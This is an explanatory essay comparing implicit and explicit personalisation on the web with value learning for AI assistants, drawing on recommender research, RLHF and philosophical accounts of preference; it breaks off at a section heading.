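# Implicit and explicit personalisation as a model for learning what AI users want

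## Personalisation by observation, personalisation by choice, and value learning

Personalisation means tailoring a product or service to the person who uses it. On the web, it usually means that two people who open the same page see different news, products or videos. Writers on the web call personalisation implicit when the website bases it on watching what each visitor does, and explicit when it lets each visitor choose. AI researchers face a similar choice of evidence in value learning, the problem of inferring what people want so that an AI system can act on it. An assistant can observe its user or ask her, and the two methods do not always give the same answer.

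### Implicit, explicit and hybrid

Implicit personalisation adapts a system to a person using behaviour that the person did not mean as an instruction or a judgement, as when an online bookshop recommends detective novels to a customer who has bought several. Explicit personalisation uses choices that the person makes for that purpose. *Personalization in Search* (Hearst, 2009), a chapter of a textbook on search interfaces, gives the example of web portals where users pick the news feeds, the cities for the weather report and the sports teams shown on their home page.

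Hybrid personalisation combines implicit and explicit personalisation. YouTube bases its homepage mainly on what a viewer has watched, but the viewer can also mark a video "Not interested", and YouTube uses those marks to decide what to leave out.

Writers use different terms for the two forms. In his blog post *What is personalization*, Greg Linden (2004) kept "personalization" for the implicit form ("you are what you click on and what you buy") and called the explicit form "customization" ("you are what you say you are"). Other authors use "customization" for both. The line between the two forms is also blurred. In *Recommending based on Implicit Feedback*, Jannach, Lerche and Zanker (2018) draw it by the user's intention: feedback is explicit when the user deliberately gives the system an opinion. A bookmark is therefore implicit feedback, even though the user makes it on purpose, because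 the user wants to find the page again. They acknowledge that a star rating may be partly a note to oneself, and they treat the distinction as a continuum.

The word "explicit" can describe either the data or the control. *A Taxonomy of Web Personalization* (Weinmann, Schneider and Robra-Bissantz, 2013) separates how a site acquires its data from who decides how the site uses them. A shop may ask new customers about their tastes in a registration form and then decide by itself what to show them. Changing a setting is stronger than supplying this kind of evidence, because the setting takes effect as the user chose it and the system has nothing left to infer.

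### Where the distinction came from

Part of it comes from research on search engines. In a technique called relevance feedback, a person marks which search results are relevant, and the search engine uses the marks to build a better query. Kelly and Teevan (2003), in *Implicit Feedback for Inferring User Preference*, date the technique back more than thirty years. Traditionally, it requires people to do extra work, such as marking documents or answering questions about their interests. Researchers therefore began to replace the marks with observations of what searchers do anyway, such as how long they read a document and whether they save or print it.

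The same idea also arose in web design. In *Adaptive Web Sites* (1997), Perkowitz and Etzioni pointed out that web servers already recorded every page request, but almost no site used these records to improve itself. They challenged AI researchers to build sites that would. They described two ways to adapt a site to an individual visitor. Manual customisation let visitors specify what they wanted to see, as on the Microsoft Network's home pages. Path prediction guessed where a visitor was heading and offered a shortcut.

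Some systems of that time already combined asking users with observing them. WebWatcher asked visitors in broad terms what they were looking for, followed the links they took, and asked on departure whether they had found it. It treated the paths of those who said yes as good examples and highlighted the same links for later visitors with the same goal. Perkowitz and Etzioni wondered whether such systems could drop the requirement that users provide information about themselves, a burden they hoped to remove.

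The plainest statement of that hope came from research on recommender systems, which suggest films, articles or products that a user will probably like. Most research systems of the 1990s relied on ratings that users typed in. In *Implicit Feedback for Recommender Systems*, Oard and Kim (1998) asked whether behaviour could replace those ratings, and sketched two methods. A system could convert observations, such as the time a user spent on an article, into the rating the user would have given, and then predict further ratings from these. Or it could predict how the user would behave towards a new article and estimate from that behaviour how much the user would value it. Both methods produce a predicted rating. Researchers turned to behaviour because it was easier to collect than judgements that users were too busy to give, but they still treated those judgements as the standard of success.

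### Why recommender systems rely on behaviour

Nichols (1998), in *Implicit Rating and Filtering*, observed that systems built on explicit ratings need a great many of them to work. Each rating takes effort, often with no immediate benefit to the person who makes it. Users were also reluctant to adjust settings. Hearst reports a study of My Yahoo, a portal built around customisation, in which a majority of active users had not customised their pages. She also cites interviews with 18 Google engineers, of whom only three used the company's own service for standing news alerts. The others said that writing the profiles was too much work. Ordinary users were unlikely to take trouble that the company's own engineers would not. Linden, replying to a reader who wanted a mix of both methods, concluded that customisation is good for correcting the system's mistakes but that most people will keep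 the default.

Ratings are often unavailable. Jannach and colleagues note that most items in Amazon's catalogue have none, and that a social network can hardly ask its members to rate one another as potential friends. In *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (2008), Hu, Koren and Volinsky could not ask viewers anything, so they built a recommender for television shows from viewing records alone.

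Every user produces behavioural data without extra effort, whereas in many domains only a few heavy users provide enough ratings to learn from. A model trained on ratings alone may therefore fit the tastes of those few and serve everyone else badly.

A large amount of behavioural data is useful only if behaviour carries information about what people like. Kelly and Teevan describe several early experiments that tested whether it does, though they say researchers generally thought implicit measures less accurate than explicit ones. In 1994 Morita and Shinoda had eight people read every article posted to their newsgroups for six weeks, about 8,000 in all, and rate how interesting each one was. People spent longer on the articles they rated as interesting. The best simple rule was to flag anything a person had read for more than 20 seconds. About 70% of the flagged articles were interesting,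 but they included only 30% of all the interesting ones. In 2001 Claypool and colleagues gave 75 students a modified browser that asked for a rating whenever a page closed. Students spent more time and scrolled more on pages they rated higher, but the number of mouse clicks did not help predict the rating.

These results are modest and come from small groups, but a recommender does not need much more. It only has to beat a list that is the same for everybody, it will soon have more data, and a bad suggestion takes the user only a moment to dismiss.

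More recently, large platforms have returned to asking users questions. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a change to how Facebook recommends short videos. Recommendations had relied on measures of engagement, such as likes and watch time, but Meta now also surveys users inside the feed. According to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026), Meta asks users "How well does this video match your interests?" and gives them five possible answers. Meta reports that a model trained on the answers raised both satisfaction and engagement.

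Another of Meta's controls is a pair of buttons marked Show More and Show Less. Likes and other interactions give Meta billions of indirect examples of what people enjoy, but more data does not remove the difficulty that some users like a post and then press Show Less.

### Value learning and the reward function

A feed can handle such contradictions by showing a little less of something. They matter more for an AI system that acts on a person's behalf, such as by ordering her food or booking her travel. Designers often describe the system's goal with a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how much the person wants it. A reward function for lunch might give soup a 6 and a sandwich a 4. The system then searches for the actions that lead to the highest numbers.

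Writing such a rule by hand is easy for a board game and very hard for most of what people care about. A function that rewarded a cleaning robot for the absence of visible dirt would also fully reward it for sweeping the dirt under the carpet. In value learning, researchers instead try to infer the reward function from evidence about people. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, list the kinds of evidence that others have tried, including statements in ordinary language, demonstrations of a task, ratings, and comparisons between two outcomes. One method starts from the state of a room people have been living in, on the assumption that they have already arranged it to suit themselves. Much of this list would be familiar to a web designer, since some of the evidence comes from watching people and some from asking them.

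Chatbot developers use one form of value learning, reinforcement learning from human feedback, on a large scale. People choose the better of two answers to the same question, or score a single answer. The developers fit a reward function to these ratings to predict which answers people will prefer, then train the chatbot to give answers that the function scores highly. This counts as asking people what they want, since the raters know they are passing judgement. It is not necessarily personalisation, however. The raters are often hired for the work, and a single reward function fitted to many people's ratings describes what they prefer on the whole, which may not be what a particular user wants.

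Economists make a related distinction between revealed and stated preferences. A revealed preference is one that an observer infers from a person's choices. For example, somebody who buys tea when coffee costs the same has revealed a preference for tea. A stated preference is one that the person reports, for example in a survey. Paul Samuelson introduced the idea of revealed preference in 1938, hoping to base a theory of demand on what consumers buy, without any claims about what goes on in their minds. Surveys are useful when there is no purchase to observe, such as when a government wants to know how much residents value clean air.

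The economists' distinction between revealed and stated preferences does not exactly match the web designers' distinction between implicit and explicit personalisation. Buying a book and changing a setting are both choices, so an economist could infer a preference from either, but a web designer would call the purchase implicit and the setting explicit.

### Toast and cake

Krasheninnikov and colleagues illustrate the problem using the example of Alice, who says she wants avocado toast, which is healthy, but has almost always eaten cake, which is tasty. An AI system choosing for her will conclude that toast has the higher reward if it learns from language, but that cake does if it learns from revealed preferences. Each method may assign high confidence to its conclusion, even though at least one conclusion is wrong.

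The paper offers two explanations. Alice may have asked for toast only to impress her friends, in which case the cake is the better guide and the language method went wrong by relying on what she said. Or she may sincerely want to eat healthily and eat cake only in moments of weakness. Then her words are the better guide, and the mistake was to treat each slice of cake as a considered choice.

More evidence of the same sort would not settle the matter, because both explanations would fit a hundred more lunches of cake or another request for toast in front of the same friends. Asking Alice in private or after the meal might do better. Krasheninnikov and colleagues leave open which food she really wants. They argue that the system should become less certain when its sources conflict, and they built an algorithm that combines the sources on that principle.

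The distinction between implicit and explicit personalisation helps a website designer sort data by where they come from and what the user has to do to provide them. An AI system choosing Alice's lunch already has its data sorted this way, since it observed the cake and was told about the toast. It still needs a reason to believe one over the other, or a way to weigh both. Is "observe or ask" a useful model for such a system, or does it only name the two sources of evidence that the system has to reconcile?

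## Settings, stated priorities, ratings and behaviour

When Alice says she wants avocado toast, she could be ordering today's lunch or describing how she likes to eat. An assistant can simply fill an order, but if she is describing her tastes, it still has to work out whether she would want toast today. A web designer might call both statements explicit, along with the five stars Alice gave a café last week. Together, the labels "implicit" and "explicit" cover at least four kinds of signal: settings and instructions, stated priorities, ratings, and behavioural signals.

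### Four kinds of signal

Users can request a particular change through a setting or an instruction, and the system makes it without inferring anything. On the web, explicit personalisation often means only this. Adobe's *Personalization*, a page of software documentation, uses the term for letting users choose from a list of content sources. Chatbot users make such requests when they choose a voice or type "answer in French".

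A stated priority is what a user says matters in general. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses such statements from PRISM, a public dataset about what people want from chatbots. Before talking to any chatbot, participants scored the importance of eight qualities from 0 to 100, including that a model "produces factual and informative responses". A chatbot asked to answer in French can simply do so, but to act on a score of 89 for factuality, it has to work out which of two possible answers is more factual and how much fluency or brevity to give up for greater factuality.

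A chatbot also has to decide when a priority applies, since somebody who enjoys jokes may not want one in a letter of condolence. *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (2026) tests chatbots on this kind of decision. In one version of the test, the chatbot reviews earlier conversations with a user and labels the preferences in each one "Apply" or "Suppress" for the current request.

A rating applies to one particular output. In PRISM, up to four chatbots answered each participant's opening message, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100. A high score shows that the participant liked that answer, but not what she liked about it or what she would like in reply to a different question. The system has to generalise from the score, and comments can help with this. *Toward User Preference Alignment in LLM Recommendation via Explicit Context Feedback* (2026) gives the example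 of a hotel review that reads "Loved the cleanliness and friendly staff". Unlike a star rating, the review names features that other hotels may share.

A behavioural signal is something a user does for her own purposes, such as moving her eyes down a page to read it, rather than to express an opinion. Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, recorded how 59 crowdworkers moved the mouse while reading chatbot answers, and used the workers' webcams to estimate where they were looking.

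| Signal | Is the user trying to tell the system something? | Does the system obey or infer? | One case or in general? | Does the system know what the user turned down? | Is the act deliberate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting or instruction ("answer in French") | Yes | Obey | Either | Yes for a menu, usually not for a typed instruction | Yes |
| Stated priority ("accuracy matters most to me") | Yes | Infer | In general | No, because the user has not chosen between particular answers | Yes |
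| Rating (a score, a thumbs-up, a choice between two answers) | Yes | Infer | One case | Yes for a choice between two answers, no for a single score or thumbs-up | Yes |
| Behavioural signal (clicking, lingering, buying, leaving) | No | Infer | One case | Sometimes | Sometimes |

Behaviour can be deliberate, as a purchase or a bookmark usually is, without being a message to the system. It is also often hard to tell from behaviour what the user turned down. A person who chooses one of two answers has seen both, so the choice shows which one they rejected. A film missing from a viewing history was not necessarily rejected, because, as *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* (2025) points out, a user who has never interacted with an item may never have come across it.

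### Five meanings of "implicit" and "explicit"

Researchers disagree about where to put some of these signals, largely because they use the two labels to answer different questions.

One way to distinguish explicit from implicit feedback is by what the person was trying to do. Jannach and colleagues use this test, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also classifies feedback by purpose. *Evaluation of Interactive Machine Learning Systems* (2018) adds awareness as a criterion: people who give explicit feedback know that the system will interpret it as a judgement, whereas people who give implicit feedback may not know that the system is learning from them.

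This test still leaves room for dispute because people do the same thing for different reasons. *Understanding WeChat User Preferences and "Wow" Diffusion* (2021) lists retweets as explicit feedback, whereas *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (Li, Kuo and colleagues, 2025) lists forwarding as implicit. The 2025 paper also lists likes as implicit, but *Intelligent Algorithm Selection for Recommender Systems* calls them explicit. A person who forwards a post is usually addressing her friends, and a like may be meant for the author, the recommender or both.

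Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish explicit from implicit feedback partly by how much processing it needs before a machine can use it. With explicit feedback, the system uses the raw measurement, such as the position of a slider, as it is. With implicit feedback, a statistical model has to interpret the measurement first. Ordinary language therefore counts as implicit. If the owner of a household robot gives it 2 out of 5 in an app, the feedback is explicit, but if she tells it "I was not satisfied with the behavior", the feedback is implicit. The 2023 survey builds on an earlier version of this framework but classes natural language as explicit.

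A test based on processing is ambiguous because "inference" can mean either reading a signal or generalising from it, and a system has to do both. The robot can easily read a rating of 2, but it still does not know whether it should clean more thoroughly or more quietly. *Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has this problem because it defines explicit preferences as those that an AI agent can use without additional inference, yet lists ratings among the explicit signals.

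Chen and colleagues distinguish general priorities from judgements of particular cases. They treat ratings as revealed preferences and compare them with the priorities that the same people stated beforehand. Recommender researchers instead treat ratings as stated preferences. Both classifications are reasonable. A rating resembles a statement when compared with a click, because the user is passing judgement on purpose. It looks more like a choice when compared with a questionnaire about what matters in general, because the researcher has to work out from many scores whether the user was rewarding accuracy, length or something else.

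*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses "explicit" and "implicit" in two ways. The researchers invited 530 PRISM participants back to compare personalised and ordinary chatbots. They call personalisation explicit when the information about the user is in the prompt, the text that the model receives with a request, and implicit when it is in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They also contrast "explicit preference measures", such as rankings, with "implicit behavioural signals", such as which chatbot a participant wrote to first. Separately, they asked participants about "active" methods, which use judgements that people supply on purpose, and "passive" methods, which do not use such judgements. These labels can combine in different ways. A model trained on a user's ratings personalises implicitly, because what it learned is in its weights, but the method is active.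 A prompt that gives the user's age and job personalises explicitly, but the method is passive because the user has not expressed any preference.

Several chatbot benchmarks (standard tests) use "implicit" to describe how a preference is worded. In *PersonaMem-v2* (2025), an implicit preference is one a chatbot must infer from subtle cues in past conversations. *APM* (2026), which tests whether chatbots can adapt their style, uses the word for personalisation from conversation history alone, without any stated preferences. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) shows most clearly how little implicit and explicit preferences may differ. A language model created its implicit preferences by rewriting each explicit one as a dialogue that never says "this is my preference", under instructions to keep the same strength and scope.

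Guo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Natural Personalization*, arrange such expressions on a scale from explicit to implicit. At the explicit end, the user states the preference outright or mentions it during a conversation about something else. Further along, she might say that she finds it hard to understand how people drag themselves onto a treadmill every day. At the implicit end, she mentions in separate conversations that she is willing to try the gym, that she cannot stick with it, and that a dance class feels great. Guo and colleagues complain that an earlier benchmark, PrefEval, counted as implicit a request for a gluten-free snack "due to my severe intolerance", which they consider close to their explicit category. All of these examples, even the implicit ones, are things users put into words and could have left out, rather than behavioural signals such as clicks or glances.

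### Hard cases

Real signals often fit more than one row of the table, or fit a row for the wrong reason.

Some users give a thumbs-up out of politeness, in the way that a diner tells the waiter that everything was lovely. They press the button deliberately, but they are not judging the answer. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) describes users who praised a chatbot to encourage it to help with harmful tasks. In either case, the system could easily treat the approval as evidence of quality. Metz and colleagues advise developers to consider how often a person uses an optional button, because people who use it rarely tend to save it for answers that they find very good or very bad.

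When a user types "No, shorter" in mid-conversation, Liu and colleagues would class the message as implicit feedback, along with requests such as "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" By the survey's test of purpose it is explicit, since the user is plainly telling the chatbot what was wrong. The message is both an instruction to rewrite the answer and a poor rating of its length. The user may prefer short answers in general, or she may only need this one to fit on a slide. The chatbot can shorten the answer without knowing which is true, but it needs to judge which is more likely before it answers her next question. Chen and colleagues class requests for shorter or longer answers as "concrete feedback", a category separate from both priorities and ratings. Their examples come from comments that participants wrote after each conversation.

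When a user edits an assistant's draft of an email before sending it, she wants a better email and may not be thinking about the assistant at all. Her edit is therefore a behavioural signal when classified by purpose. It can still be more useful evidence than a rating, because the system has both versions and can identify exactly what she changed. The 2023 survey describes a proposal by Jeon and colleagues to treat the corrected version as preferred to the original, which turns every edit into a comparison. This works less well for the parts she left unchanged, since she may have approved of them or run out of time. Some changes, such as correcting the date of a meeting, give the assistant a fact about her calendar but no evidence of her taste.

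**Asking for a new answer.** Many chatbots have a button that produces another answer to the same question. Pressing it is an instruction the chatbot can obey, but it may also be a sign of dissatisfaction. Liu and colleagues count rephrasing a request to get a better answer as negative feedback. But somebody looking for a slogan may want five to choose from and end up using the first. Even when the user did dislike the first answer, pressing the button doesn't show what she wanted instead. The survey makes a similar point about emergency stops on robots, which show that the robot should not continue but not what it should do. It calls the stop implicit feedback because the person presses it to prevent something bad, not to teach the robot.

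**Switching off memory.** Some chatbots keep details from past conversations to use in later ones, and let users turn this off. The system should obey the setting but infer little else from it. Li and colleagues interviewed 34 users of Chinese social media platforms, three of whom had disabled personalisation on Xiaohongshu, an app for sharing posts and videos. The researchers classify this as negative feedback that conveys overall dissatisfaction, but the reasons users gave were privacy and fear of addiction. A person who fears addiction may find the recommendations too appealing, so a platform that took the switch as a sign of dislike could misunderstand her. All three eventually turned personalisation back on, after finding the ordinary feed less relevant and engaging. Unlike most settings, a memory setting also limits the evidence a system may use. A system that kept building a profile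 of the user after she turned memory off would be disobeying her, even if it did so to serve her better.

Some users deliberately click on, swipe past or ignore posts because they know that this behaviour trains the system. Li and colleagues call this "intentional implicit feedback", and it was common among the people they interviewed. Twenty ignored posts or swiped past them to influence the feed, nearly as many as the 21 who used the "Not interested" button. Fourteen clicked on posts for the same purpose. One participant preferred swiping because she worried that if many people marked a post "Not interested", the platform might not show it to others who needed it. Because users mean these actions as feedback, they are not strictly behavioural signals, but the platform may record them in the same way as any other click or swipe.

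In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) studied a more abstract form of this problem. A literal person does whatever best serves her own goal, while a pedagogic person chooses actions that will teach the robot what the goal is. A robot can learn more from a pedagogic person if it recognises that she is teaching, but it may not know which kind of person it is watching. Milli and Dragan prove that when the person and the robot share the same payoff, wrongly assuming that the person is literal does less harm than wrongly assuming that she is pedagogic.

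That condition may not hold for a social media feed, whose owner also profits from the time people spend on it. Reading users' behaviour literally can also mislead there. Li and colleagues describe a user, Ariela, who quickly skips videos of a kind she normally enjoys because her feed has become repetitive and she hopes for something different. Taken literally, her skips would mean that she no longer likes those videos.

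### Which differences matter for inference

The difference between obeying and inferring matters most, because it determines whether the system has to learn anything. A person may choose a setting badly or change it later, but the system can apply it without knowing what she wants more generally. If the setting does not cover a situation, the system has to infer what she would want.

For everything else, the system needs an observation model, which is an assumption about how likely a person with given wants is to act or speak in a given way. That likelihood depends on the user's purpose. Suppose a developer initially thinks a user is equally likely to have liked or disliked an answer. If people press thumbs-up after 90% of the answers they like and 10% of those they dislike, a thumbs-up raises the probability that the user liked this one to 90%. If politeness makes them press it after 60%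 of the answers they dislike, the same thumbs-up raises the probability only to 60%. The developer can't work out which of these figures to use just from knowing that the signal was explicit.

Ratings and stated priorities differ in scope, so a system has to reason from them in opposite directions. It must infer a general preference that would explain a rating, and work out how a stated priority applies to a particular case. Either inference can be wrong, and the system may need both kinds of evidence to find the mistake. If a user says that brevity matters to her but gives a long answer full marks, she may have misjudged her own taste, or that question may have been an exception.

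Whether the user acted deliberately matters less than it might seem. Chang and colleagues found that mouse and eye movements helped predict which answers people preferred, even though few readers plan where to look. How a preference is worded and stored matters to engineers, who have to build a system that can recognise a hint or fit a user's tastes into a prompt. But a chatbot that correctly understands the remark about treadmills learns much the same thing as if the user had said she dislikes them.

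A signal's meaning can depend on what alternatives the person had. If the café where Alice ate cake also served avocado toast, her choice is some evidence that she preferred cake that day. If it served only cake, her choice shows at most that she would rather eat cake than eat nothing, and it doesn't conflict with anything she said about toast.

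## What "what the user actually wants" could mean

Suppose the café served both dishes and Alice still ate cake. An engineer could conclude that either her request for toast or her choice of cake was misleading. Both conclusions assume that Alice actually wanted something in particular and that one of the two signals failed to match it. Economists and philosophers disagree about what that something is, and their disagreement can mean that the café should serve her a different dish depending on who is right.

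### Six standards

The simplest standard is what a person chooses. By Samuelson's definition of revealed preference, Alice prefers cake to toast if she takes cake when she could have had toast. Her choice can't be wrong by this standard, because it defines what she prefers.

An assistant could also take Alice at her word and conclude that she wants toast. But if only her words count, she wants toast even when she is lying to impress her friends. It is more sensible to count only what she says sincerely. Even then, she may not know enough to judge, since she may never have tasted an avocado.

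The economist John Harsanyi instead considered what a person would prefer if she had all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind suited to rational choice. This is a reflective preference. *How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) uses a related term, "normative preferences", for preferences that represent a person's true interests. Reflective and normative preferences can differ, since a well-informed Alice might calmly decide that cake is worth some damage to her health.

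The philosopher Harry Frankfurt asked which of their desires people want to act on. In a 1971 paper he distinguished first-order desires, such as the desire to eat cake, from second-order desires, which are desires to have some first-order desire. A second-order volition, as Sider explains in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, is a desire for a particular desire to be the one that leads to action. Frankfurt's example is an unwilling addict, who takes a drug but wants to act on his desire to abstain. Course notes from Pomona College quote Frankfurt's remark that such a person can meaningfully say that "a force other than his own" moved him. If Alice eats cake in moments of weakness, she is a milder case.

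Frankfurt's standard depends on what Alice endorses now, even if her endorsement rests on a mistake. If she avoids cake because she wrongly believes she is diabetic, she endorses her desire for toast today but might drop it after seeing a doctor. The standard also gives no answer for people who do not care which of their desires they act on, whom Frankfurt called wantons.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman revived the older idea that what matters is how good or bad an outcome feels while the person lives through it. He called this experienced utility, to distinguish it from the utility that economists infer from choices. By this standard the better lunch is the one that feels better, counting any sluggishness that afternoon as well as the taste. Asking people how they feel is an imperfect measure because, as Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) point out in *Preference purification and the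 inner rational agent*, people who judge their overall happiness give too much weight to whatever they are thinking about at the time.

A system could also aim at what is good for Alice, whether or not she wants it or enjoys it. Infante and colleagues discuss the philosopher Daniel Hausman, who argues that well-being is not the same as satisfying your preferences, even informed and rational ones. People sometimes knowingly act against their own interests. Hausman thinks preferences are usually good evidence about well-being, but only because most people consider their own well-being when they choose. Small children are an exception. A parent who limits a two-year-old's chocolate protects the child's health, but the child is not mistaken about wanting chocolate.

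### Alice and two harder cases

Several of these standards agree once the reason for Alice's behaviour is clear. If she asked for toast only to impress her friends, then she chooses cake, would probably still choose it on reflection, and doesn't want to stop wanting it. Only her health favours toast. If she eats cake in moments of weakness, her choices still favour cake, but her sincere statements, her reflective preference and the desire she endorses all favour toast.

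It is harder to say what someone wants when he took up an ideal to impress others and now sincerely holds it. Suppose Ben joins a firm where everybody talks about literary novels. He starts asking an assistant to recommend some and comes to believe he ought to read them, but he mostly finishes thrillers. His choices therefore favour thrillers, but he says he wants literature and endorses that desire. Frankfurt's test does not depend on how he came to have it. He may find the novels boring but love the conversations about them, and reading them may do him good whatever his motive.

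On reflection, Ben might drop the ideal once he noticed where it came from, or he might decide that he had picked up a good habit for a poor reason. To predict which, a researcher has to decide whether a wish to fit in is a distortion that careful thought would remove or a reason like any other. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), a paper on how AI systems should represent values, argues that several methods economists and philosophers use to clean up preferences likewise depend on value judgements from outside the preferences themselves.

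Ben may instead have a stable preference for whatever his colleagues admire. *Nudging to donate organs* considers the similar possibility that people accept default options because they truly prefer whatever they think the policymaker recommends. If Ben is like this, his ideal is sincere but depends on his colleagues' tastes rather than on the books themselves, so he will want thrillers as soon as his colleagues admire them.

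A student with an assignment due at midnight can want the answer tonight and also want to learn the subject. Her choices are evidence of both desires, since she enrolled in the course and is now asking a chatbot for the solution. She says she wants both, and she may endorse both. Getting the answer would relieve her tonight but might lead to a miserable exam in June. Learning the subject is probably good for her, but so is handing in the assignment.

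Beshears and colleagues show how one person's choices can contradict each other. Their example is an investment, but it also fits the student. Suppose that working through the problem takes 4 units of effort and brings 6 units of benefit a day later, and that she counts anything in the future at half its value. On Monday, when she plans Tuesday's work, she halves both numbers and gets ½ × 6 − ½ × 4 = 1, so she intends to do it. On Tuesday the effort is immediate and she halves only the benefit, which gives ½ × 6 − 4 = −1, so she asks for the answer. Both the plan and the request are her choices, and Beshears and colleagues conclude that choices can't be a reliable guide in such cases without a further assumption about which ones should count. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues make that assumption in a model of users with two selves, by stipulating that the reflective self's preferences are the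 right ones.

On reflection, the student might work out which she wants more, for example if she learned that the exam would test the same method. But she might also consider every fact and still not know.

### Does choice reveal preference?

Until behavioural research took off in the 1980s and 1990s, according to *Debiasing or regularisation?*, economists broadly agreed that people reveal their preferences in their choices and that those preferences measure their welfare. Designers who optimise a feed for clicks rely on a similar argument, which runs roughly as follows:

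1. People choose what they most prefer among the options open to them.
2. So if Alice chose cake when she could have had toast, she did not prefer toast.
3. Anyone can observe a choice, nobody can observe a preference directly, and talk is cheap.
4. So choices are the best evidence of what people prefer, and perhaps the only good evidence.
5. People are better off when they get what they prefer, so a system that follows their choices serves them well.

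Some economists make the opening premise true by definition, so that preferring cake means choosing it. Sen (1977), in *Rational Fools*, objected that they then explain behaviour by preferences that they have defined by behaviour. Anyone who chooses consistently will appear to be maximising their own utility, whether they are an egoist or an altruist. Sen accepted that requiring consistency gives the theory some content, but he thought the requirement was hard to test. A person who eats cake today and toast tomorrow may be inconsistent, have changed her mind or just like variety.

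Sen also repeated a complaint from a 1973 article that the approach presumes too little, because choices are not the only source of information about preferences. He argued that it also presumes too much, because a choice may be a compromise between several considerations, and the chooser's own welfare may be only one of them. A guest who politely takes the smaller slice of cake would probably enjoy the larger one more. As Peter and Schmid (2005) explain in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, Sen's argument depends on distinguishing self-interest from sympathy and commitment. An assistant that sees only that somebody bought fair-trade coffee can't tell whether she likes the taste, feels happier when farmers do well, or thinks it right to pay more even though she gets nothing out of it.

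Hausman and others object that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Johanna Thoma. Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi paste because she thinks it is avocado cream. An observer who infers that she likes wasabi will make bad predictions about her next meal. Hausman therefore defines a preference as a person's ranking of options based on everything she considers relevant. Such a ranking can help explain a choice. If a preference were just a pattern of choices, saying that Alice took the cake because she preferred it would only restate that she took it.

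Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, accepts part of the objection about beliefs, agreeing that economists need to know how a person understood her options. But once they have described Sam as choosing what she took to be avocado cream, they can still treat her preference as a pattern in her actual and hypothetical choices. Beck sets out Thoma's two conditions for describing an option. The description must fit the person's beliefs, and it must include any feature that would change her choice if she believed it to be present or absent. If Alice would switch from cake to toast on the day before a medical check-up, an economist should treat cake before a check-up and cake on an ordinary day as different options. Thoma considers it an advantage that this approach doesn't require economists to take sides on the psychology behind the choices.

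Beck replies that the features that would change Alice's choice are the ones she cares about. So an economist who follows Thoma's rule is collecting information about her motives without calling it that.

Thoma and Beck disagree about what economists should mean by "preference". Thoma's version may be good enough for predicting what people will buy, but it is less help to an assistant choosing lunch. It deals with Sam's false belief but doesn't help with Alice, who knows what the cake is. It also doesn't show that people are better off when they get what they choose, and a designer needs to show that to justify following their clicks.

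Beshears and colleagues give evidence against that assumption. They list five circumstances in which people's choices are less likely to match their interests: when they passively accept a default, when the decision is complex, when they have little experience of it, when somebody is marketing to them, and when drawbacks and benefits come at different times. Four companies in the paper changed the default for their retirement savings plans. When employees had to sign up, 25% to 43% were in the plan six months after they started work. When the company enrolled them unless they opted out, 86% to 96% were. Staying out and staying in both count as choices, so a planner can't tell from choices alone whether employees wanted to save. Laibson (2010), one of the paper's authors, calls the view that people's choices show what they should do "a philosophical position".

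### What would reflection settle?

The case for the reflective standard is that people sometimes choose badly because they lack attention, information, ability or self-control, and those choices are a poor guide to what they want. On this view, a stable preference would remain if these lapses were removed, and a planner who served it could correct people's mistakes and still respect their own judgement. Hausman calls the attempt to reconstruct this preference "preference purification". Infante and colleagues find the same idea in the work of Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who recommend nudges, such as automatic enrolment, that leave people "better off, as judged by themselves".

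Infante and colleagues accept that this makes sense in some cases. Complicated tariffs lead some households to pay more than they need to for identical energy, and we can safely assume they would rather pay less. But Infante and colleagues doubt that a stable preference always remains once the lapses are gone. In their view, purification treats each person as an "inner rational agent" trapped inside a shell of faulty psychology, and its supporters have not explained how this agent reasons or why its preferences would be consistent.

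They imagine a cafeteria customer called Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do him, but he may still have no way to work out how much pleasure is worth how much health. If so, he makes no error of reasoning when he, like Joe, takes whatever is at the front. He could adopt a fixed preference for the sake of consistency, but he would have to make it up, and it would be odd to claim that Joe had it all along.

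In *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, Beck (2023) defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. Beck argues that purification needs only structural rationality, and therefore no inner agent. This answers the complaint about psychology, but the cafeteria still can't tell which food Joe wants, because he could make his preferences consistent by always favouring cake or by always favouring fruit.

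The objection matters less for Alice than for the student. If Alice regrets the cake every afternoon, she already has a view about which lunches were lapses, and we can learn it without imagining a perfectly rational Alice. But if the student has thought everything through and still can't decide between finishing the assignment and understanding it, they are in SuperReasoner's position.

Even where a reflective preference exists, nobody can observe it directly. Beshears and colleagues propose combining several imperfect methods of estimating normative preferences. For example, economists should give more weight to choices that people make after long experience, and some weight to what people report about their goals. In Alice's case, both the cake and the request for toast are evidence about her reflective preference, but an assistant can't assume that either one matches it.

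### Preferences made on the spot

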